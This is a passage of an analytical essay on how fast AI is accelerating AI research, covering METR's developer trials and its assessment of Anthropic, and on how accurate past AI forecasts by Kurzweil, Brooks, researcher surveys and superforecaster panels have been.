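A randomised trial can isolate the effect of AI, at least on small tasks. In early 2025 METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do in their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2025) called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. When it ran an AI agent on a few of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review.

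METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

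Both new estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, which made the time spent on a task hard to record.

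*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held those tasks back from the trial, it missed some of the largest gains. By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the method unreliable but concluded that recent models did speed developers up. The slowdown measured in early 2025 therefore no longer holds, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, since the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

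Staff surveys at AI companies have the same weakness. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and found that it provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

### From lines of code to research progress

Companies can measure code output more easily than research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

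Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what an eightfold rise in code might mean for research. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa used a standard economic formula:

researcher output = (code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research output per person. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, which AI agents don't supply. Kwa therefore borrowed a rough estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that overall progress is proportional to researcher output raised to the power 0.55. That makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

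The eightfold figure also counts lines of code, and code written with AI may take more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. At Kwa's middle figure of 1.83, eight times as many lines amounts to 4.4 times as much useful code. The table applies the formulas to different shares of coding time.

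| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher output | Overall progress | Overall progress, adjusted for wordier code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 70% | 4.3 times | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |

So eight times as much code could mean that AI progress is only 30% faster. Kwa's central estimate is that each researcher produces about 2.5 times as much, which would make overall progress roughly 70% faster. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

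Kwa found that the gain in research output hardly depends on whether code can replace other kinds of research work. If it mostly can't, researchers who code 23 times faster will cut coding to 17% of their time and produce 2.75 times as much research. If it mostly can, they might code only 4.8 times faster but spend 83% of their time on it, and produce 2.9 times as much research. In both cases they produce eight times as much code. Kwa also assumed that researchers originally spent half their time coding, and the table shows that this assumption matters much more.

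Another problem is that AI writes some code that nobody needed. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used it to build a diagram of a project's dependencies and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check, which they would never have done by hand. On the other hand, the formula assumes that AI doesn't help with reading, planning or writing. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

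Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated a speed-up of 1.6 times for engineering but only about 1.15 times for AI progress. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not speed up as much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best attempt to measure the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic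 gave it free use of its models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast. Press reports tended to omit that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

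The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions varies, the estimate runs from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly triple the earlier rate. Most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well, so this is an example of Lewis's problem.

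The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case Anthropic's own trend is probably the better guide.

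METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate subjective and substantially uncertain. It also thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

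In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions, they put the gain in their own work from Anthropic's best internal model at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it may nevertheless be about right. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument runs backwards from the doubling:

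- AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If only the software part speeds up, it has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double.
- Better software takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that figure. Allowing for uncertainty about the doubling itself, Cotra puts this at four to nine times.
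- Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up may have risen to about ten times.

The close match between ten and 12 depends on the formula. In Kwa's version, a 3.5-fold gain in researcher output is enough to double the pace, and a 12-fold gain would nearly quadruple it, so the poll would contradict METR's estimate.

The largest problem is that outsiders can't check the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks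 too. Anyone who relies on the 80% figure is therefore mostly trusting METR's judgement, which may still be right.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if the increase is plausibly due to AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed. In the private version of the same risk report, Anthropic was less sure, with a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed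 it. The best available measurement can't distinguish 1.5 from 2.8, which makes a threshold at exactly two hard to apply.

### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to follow how much AI research is done by AI.

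IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous on none.

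The rise from 1% to 26% is striking, but Claude rated Claude's contribution, and it used a scale with discrete grades. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks, a modest improvement could have moved them all into the higher grade at once. The 26% also doesn't measure speed. If those tasks had taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

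### Longer tasks and tasks without clear answers

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones an AI completes. It then estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people two hours, but it can't necessarily replace a person for two hours of an ordinary working day.

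According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, AI time horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and were now growing about tenfold a year. But tenfold gains may not all be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

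The tests are also becoming too easy. The tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 the best models could do almost everything in an expanded set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, published on 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but paying several experts to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive, so METR has to estimate how long some tasks would take people.

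Open-ended tasks are harder still, because no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Meanwhile, some other abilities kept improving exponentially. Training probably explains the difference. Companies improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. But it can take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

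The futurist and writer Ramez Naam thinks that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Gaps this large are hard to dismiss, but success rates on real work are also hard to interpret, because researchers ask for some things that nobody could deliver. If a fifth of their requests were impossible, a perfect AI would succeed only 80% of the time. Naam also had no comparable figures for Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

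### Feedback loop, benchmark tuning or a temporary jump

Tuning to benchmarks could explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. Companies train models heavily on problems whose answers can be checked, and AECI consists largely of such problems, so scores can rise faster than the models' usefulness. The results on open-ended tasks fit this explanation. However, tuning would have had to get much stronger after October 2025 to make scores rise 1.9 times as fast, and there is no public evidence that it did. METR also drew on evidence other than benchmarks, though most of it is redacted.

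The speedup could also be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could suggest a one-time step with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. Mythos is a much more capable model that Anthropic's staff were using by early 2026. The unreleased models count against a single jump, because they continue the faster trend. There are also possibilities between a single jump and a steady doubling. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes any later improvement look larger.

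More compute could produce such a jump. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast growth in horizons will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. A company that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips, but once the share is 50%, it can at most double it. METR had data on the compute that Anthropic used for different kinds of training and still rejected faster compute growth as the explanation, which is fairly strong evidence against it for this company and period. Still, the growth of time horizons sped up in 2024, before AI tools were helping experienced developers at all in METR's trial, so progress can evidently speed up a lot without a feedback loop.

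It seems very likely that AI is now giving AI research some help, and the figure of about 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimates is a reasonable guess at how much. One year of noisy AECI scores is too short to show whether the help is compounding. A one-time doubling of research speed would put the scores on a steeper straight line, while a self-sustaining loop would bend the line upwards. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding. METR's report was also the biggest single reason why the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward.

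The staff's own productivity estimates allow a rough check on whether the loop sustains itself. They rose from about four times in a March survey to about 12 times in the October polls. AECI was rising by about 29 points a year, so it gained about 17 points while the estimates tripled, which is roughly 7% more productivity per point. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at about 15% per point if r is 1, and about 7% on the most favourable estimate of r, which assumes software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. Even if the emoji votes are accurate, the loop sustains itself only on that estimate.

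## How accurate individual predictions about AI have been

Many people have named a date for human-level AI and been wrong, and sceptics often cite this record to dismiss forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But people who score old predictions disagree widely about how bad the record is. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) concluded that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were right. Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of several futurists in 2022, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

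### Why predictions are hard to score

In a 1990 book, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by around the end of the decade, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. The prediction was easy to score because it had a date, there was one champion, and the rules of chess define winning.

Many of Kurzweil's later predictions are much vaguer. For 2019, he wrote that a growing part of most jobs would consist of the employee's own learning, and that this would complicate questions of responsibility. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* had no idea what he meant and wondered whether it was about spotting shirking workers.

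The number of predictions also depends on how the scorer divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer scorer marked the first claim false and the second true. The passage is half right if it counts as two predictions and wrong if it counts as one. Scorers have counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions for 2009 in the same book.

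Few of these predictions came with a probability, and without one a hit rate is weak evidence of skill. Someone who gives ten bold ideas a 10% chance each, and sees one happen, has judged the odds well despite being right only 10% of the time. A cautious forecaster can be right every time. Luu notes that the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people with rash opinions. That shows good judgement, but with this method Caplan would never have predicted a big change until it was nearly certain.

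### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to study the whole record of predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected 257 made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year so that he could compare them. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median answer. When people gave dates only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used those dates unchanged.

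The midpoint rule was a reasonable way to graph messy material, but it loses a lot of information. It turns Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, so his prediction looks like a failure although the range has four years left. It turns McCarthy's 1977 prediction of "five to 500 years" into 2229.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). A popular explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass the researcher much. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, but that is a small sample, and they came from the same collection, so some resemblance was inevitable.

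Armstrong and Sotala found in their 2012 paper that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates for human-level AI. People often cite this as showing that experts are no more accurate than anyone else, but most of the dates had not yet arrived, so nobody could check, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted that experts might still be more accurate. Their better evidence that expert predictions are unreliable is that experts often disagreed by fifty years or more, so many of them must be wrong whenever AI arrives. This is unsurprising, since people develop good judgement mainly on tasks that give them quick feedback, and someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for any.

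Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine formulated in 2007, influenced by Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the gaps had been spread evenly over 60 years, so the data give the law very little support. The looser claim that people like to predict AI within their lifetimes could still be true, since a 30-year-old who expects AI in 20 years would fit it without fitting the law.

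The collection itself has problems. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a later version of it and found that about 70% came from three groups:

- 5 from the earliest AI scientists
- 18 from a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s
- 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel carried out in 2011 and 2012

That leaves 19 others. (Muehlhauser's own figure is 29, which would make the total 75.) Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by the institute whose contractors collected the forecasts. Muehlhauser thinks people with different contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different predictions. The compilers also worked mostly without the original texts, and he often found discrepancies when he checked them.

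The cluster of forecasts at about 20 years may partly reflect the habits of one social circle. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, so it doesn't support the popular picture of constant false alarms. Muehlhauser found that the AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that reproduced specialists' knowledge in narrow fields.

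### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil is a better test case than most forecasters because he wrote down so many dated predictions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, made his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, one of their five case studies. Here are the main attempts to score him:

| Scorer | Predictions | Share judged correct |
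|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% entirely or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% entirely or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% of ratings true or weakly true |
| A second group of volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 30% of ratings true or weakly true |
| Luu, 2022 | 59, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% correct |

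IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* called scoring Kurzweil's predictions "a difficult and contentious exercise" and reported his own count from 2010. He judged 115 predictions entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong, which put 86% in the first two categories. "Essentially correct" included predictions he expected to come true within a few years, arguing that his book had made predictions for decades, not single years. He still quoted the 86% figure to Fortune (2017), though he named his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss.

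In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong found that volunteers were almost evenly split on whether Kurzweil's predictions had come true, with 46% of their ratings being "false" or "weakly false". He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own accuracy.

Luu's 7% is not directly comparable because it covers a different list, taken from Wikipedia, that includes many predictions for 2019, which did much worse than those for 2009. Luu also counted a prediction as correct only if every part of it was true. The table shows three cases in which Luu and Kurzweil judged nearly the same prediction differently.

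| Prediction for around 2009 | Kurzweil's reason for counting it as correct | Luu's reason for counting it as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones that translate speech | Translation apps were popular on phones by December 2009 | The technology was "basically hopeless in 2010" |
| Displays in eyeglasses | Some companies sold them and the US Army used them, and he had not said they would be common | Pilots already used head-mounted displays in 1999, so limited use proves nothing |
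| Very small or wearable personal computers | People carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins | Of the sizes listed (rings, pins, credit cards and books), only the last was right |

The disagreement over the translation and eyeglasses predictions is about whether a technology has to exist, work well or be widespread for the prediction to count as correct. Kurzweil has a fair case on translation, because the apps did exist. His defence of the wearable computer prediction is much weaker, because he had predicted computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", which doesn't describe a phone carried in a shirt pocket.

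Luu can also be too strict. Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection) would be in wide use in 2019. Luu marked this wrong because the word "and" required both parts to be true. But neural networks were in wide use by then, which few people in 1999 expected. That part was one of Kurzweil's best predictions about AI and should have earned some credit.

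The same ratings can give different results depending on how they are combined. In a later volunteer assessment of 105 predictions for 2019, 12% of individual ratings were "true". When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, the average was closest to "true" for only three of the 105 (3%). Neither figure is a precise measure of accuracy, since an average rounds to "true" only if nearly all the raters agree.

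### Devices and daily life

Kurzweil predicted what machines would do more accurately than how people would use them. One of the few predictions Luu marked correct was that people would be able to talk to their computers in 2009. Kurzweil also predicted that most text in 2009 would come from speech recognition, and that speech and gestures would have replaced keyboards by 2019, but people kept typing.

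Several of his other predictions for 2019 also depended on a machine working and then on schools, lawmakers or employers reorganising around it. He predicted that simulated teachers would do most of the teaching, with human adults acting as counsellors. The law would forbid people to drive on highways without computer assistance, and there would be very few accidents. Most workers would spend most of their time learning new skills.

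Kurzweil made a different mistake about lifespans by treating medicine as if it improved like computer chips, which the data available in 2001 already contradicted. He wrote that year that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years. Luu points out that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved his predicted date for that milestone to 2029.

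Luu also criticises Kurzweil for assuming that companies would use better technology to give customers a better experience. In 2005 Kurzweil expected that shopping online would soon mean entering a virtual world with no inflexible menus or forms. A company can just as easily use the technology to provide the same service, or a worse one, more cheaply.

None of these scorers published separate results for devices and for social changes, so the contrast rests on examples, and it has exceptions. Kurzweil says he foresaw that decentralised communications would help bring down the Soviet Union. The two predictions for 2019 that volunteers rated most accurate were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a political issue. Both are about society, but it is easier to predict that a social problem will continue than to predict how a new machine will change it.

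### Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, is a sceptical counterpart to the optimistic Kurzweil. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are predictions that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year.

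In his eighth annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Some readers thought this absurdly pessimistic, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He had also hoped to see a laboratory robot carry a parcel from a van through a front door by about 2025, but said he had seen nothing close.

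Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions are easier to get right than Kurzweil's. "No earlier than 2027" is correct if the event happens in 2027, in 2090 or never. Someone who predicted in 2018 that nothing would change before 2100 would have done well on most of Brooks's list, though not all of it.

AI has overtaken some of Brooks's predictions, and he interprets these generously too. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. By August 2025, Waymo, Google's sister company, had roughly 1,800 driverless taxis in five cities, according to estimates he cites. In a summer update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) still treats the prediction as open because remote staff can tell the cars what to do and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers leave open.

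He has a point, because during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that stopped cars blocked junctions. But his prediction didn't mention remote helpers, and a passenger in San Francisco would reasonably say that the service exists. In the same update, he agreed to count Waymo-style services for a prediction about 50 cities, where counting them could not make him wrong.

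His best-known success also depends on interpretation. He predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the idea. He says large language models fulfil this prediction, and both the timing and the earlier publication fit. But he explains that these models use deep neural networks, so they extended deep learning rather than replacing it. He admits he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

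Brooks expected a conversational agent with long-term memory and no repetitive habits to be in use by 2025. He now says he was too optimistic, because language models lack a proper memory of events. He seems too hard on himself, since commercial chatbots could recall earlier conversations by then, though imperfectly.

His record is strongest on deployment. He argues that people go wrong by assuming that research ideas, hype, large-scale use and economic change all move at the same speed. The summer update settled seven more predictions early, leaving 19, including five that something won't happen before 2050.

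### What past failures say about new forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI. The record of past predictions supports this, especially for dates that come from a researcher's hunch. Someone who was confident of 2045 should therefore take both earlier and later dates, such as 2030 and 2070, more seriously.

The record gives much less support to the claim that a new forecast will fail because the old ones did. Whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2100, every prediction of an earlier date will have failed, so the list of failures up to 2026 would look much the same in either case.

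Seventy years without success are still some evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for cases where we know only how many attempts have failed, puts the chance of success next year at 1 in 72, or about 1.4%. But the rule ignores all other evidence. In 1996, after almost 40 years of failed predictions about chess, it would have given a computer about a 2.4% chance of beating the world champion in 1997. Anyone who knew that Deep Blue had already won a game against Kasparov could have made a much better estimate. Simon's 1957 chess forecast was wrong by 30 years, but its failure gave people in 1996 almost no information about how close the machines were.

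Muehlhauser found that some people at the time had seen the problems behind the early failures. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods of the 1960s in a 1965 report, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that computers had unusual difficulty with pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a new kind of machine, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. This describes modern neural networks well, although they run on digital chips.

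A sceptic in 1965 could therefore point to specific things that computers couldn't do and explain why existing methods would not make them possible. Machines now recognise patterns and translate well, so a sceptic today needs new examples. Judgement is a better one, since METR found in 2026 that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Unlike Simon's and Minsky's mistakes, that finding is a reason to doubt a particular forecast, and it can be tested again on the next model.

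Past failed predictions are more relevant where the obstacles have changed less. Even with better AI, a school still has to change its timetable and a city still has to approve a taxi service, and Kurzweil and Brooks were both too optimistic about changes of this kind. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion go well beyond anything measured so far, so the success of shorter extrapolations gives them limited support.

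The old joke that AI is always 20 years away doesn't fit the newest forecasts very well. A forecaster who names 2027 in November 2026 will probably still be working when the prediction can be checked.

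## How accurate surveys, tournaments and scenarios have been

A single forecaster can be unusually bold or lucky, so researchers have also collected forecasts from large groups. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute asks specialists and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, about AI. Over the past two years, AI has improved faster than most of these groups expected. The main exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improved somewhat faster than it actually has.

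### Surveys of AI researchers

The main question in the AI Impacts surveys is when unaided machines will be able to outperform people at every task, if nothing seriously disrupts science. In 2016, 352 researchers gave a combined 50% chance of this by 2061, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). In 2022, the corresponding date from 738 researchers was about 2060. ChatGPT came out a few months later. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

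People still quote AI researchers' forecast of 2047, which is three years old. The newest published survey round, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought".

The surveys also ask when all occupations will be fully automatable. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after their date for tasks. In 2022 they had said 2164. The dates for tasks and occupations are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that beats people at all of them should be able to do the job. The question was when machines could do the jobs, not when employers would have replaced their staff, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to full automation also requiring economic deployment. Some respondents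 may have been thinking about employers anyway, or "every occupation" may have made them think of nurses and judges when "every task" did not.

The AI Futures Project notes another large wording effect in the 2023 survey. Researchers gave different forecasts depending on whether they were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given probability. The group takes this as a sign that most of the researchers had not thought much about the subject, which seems fair.

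AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the full range of answers and combining the two questions into one forecast. Showing the range is clearly an improvement, but combining the questions is less attractive because it hides the contradiction between the two answers in a single number. Currently, people can quote 2047 to make AI researchers sound bullish or 2116 to make them sound sceptical.

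The same researchers were divided about the consequences, and nobody can score their forecasts yet. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

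### Specialists and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI and other risks to humanity. Both groups underestimated how much AI would progress by 2025, the superforecasters by more than the specialists. Neither group expected an AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as July 2025.

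The institute then set up a standing panel that regularly answers new questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize.

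AI solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. An early success doesn't refute a forecast of 60% by 2040. But if the experts had spread that 60% evenly over 15 years, they would have given only a 4% chance to the first year, when it happened.

The panel's experts disagreed a lot, which accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A reader who checked the underlying report argued that the institute had misreported these answers, so these two percentages are less reliable than the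 panel's other figures.

Specialists and superforecasters also differ on whether progress will accelerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which both groups estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects. They therefore seem to have doubted that AI would gain this ability at least as much as they doubted that the ability would speed up progress.

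### Forecasts against outcomes

In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and sits on the institute's panel, so some of the forecasts are his own. The table shows his results and a forecast for SWE-bench Verified from a separate survey. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software bugs.

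| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
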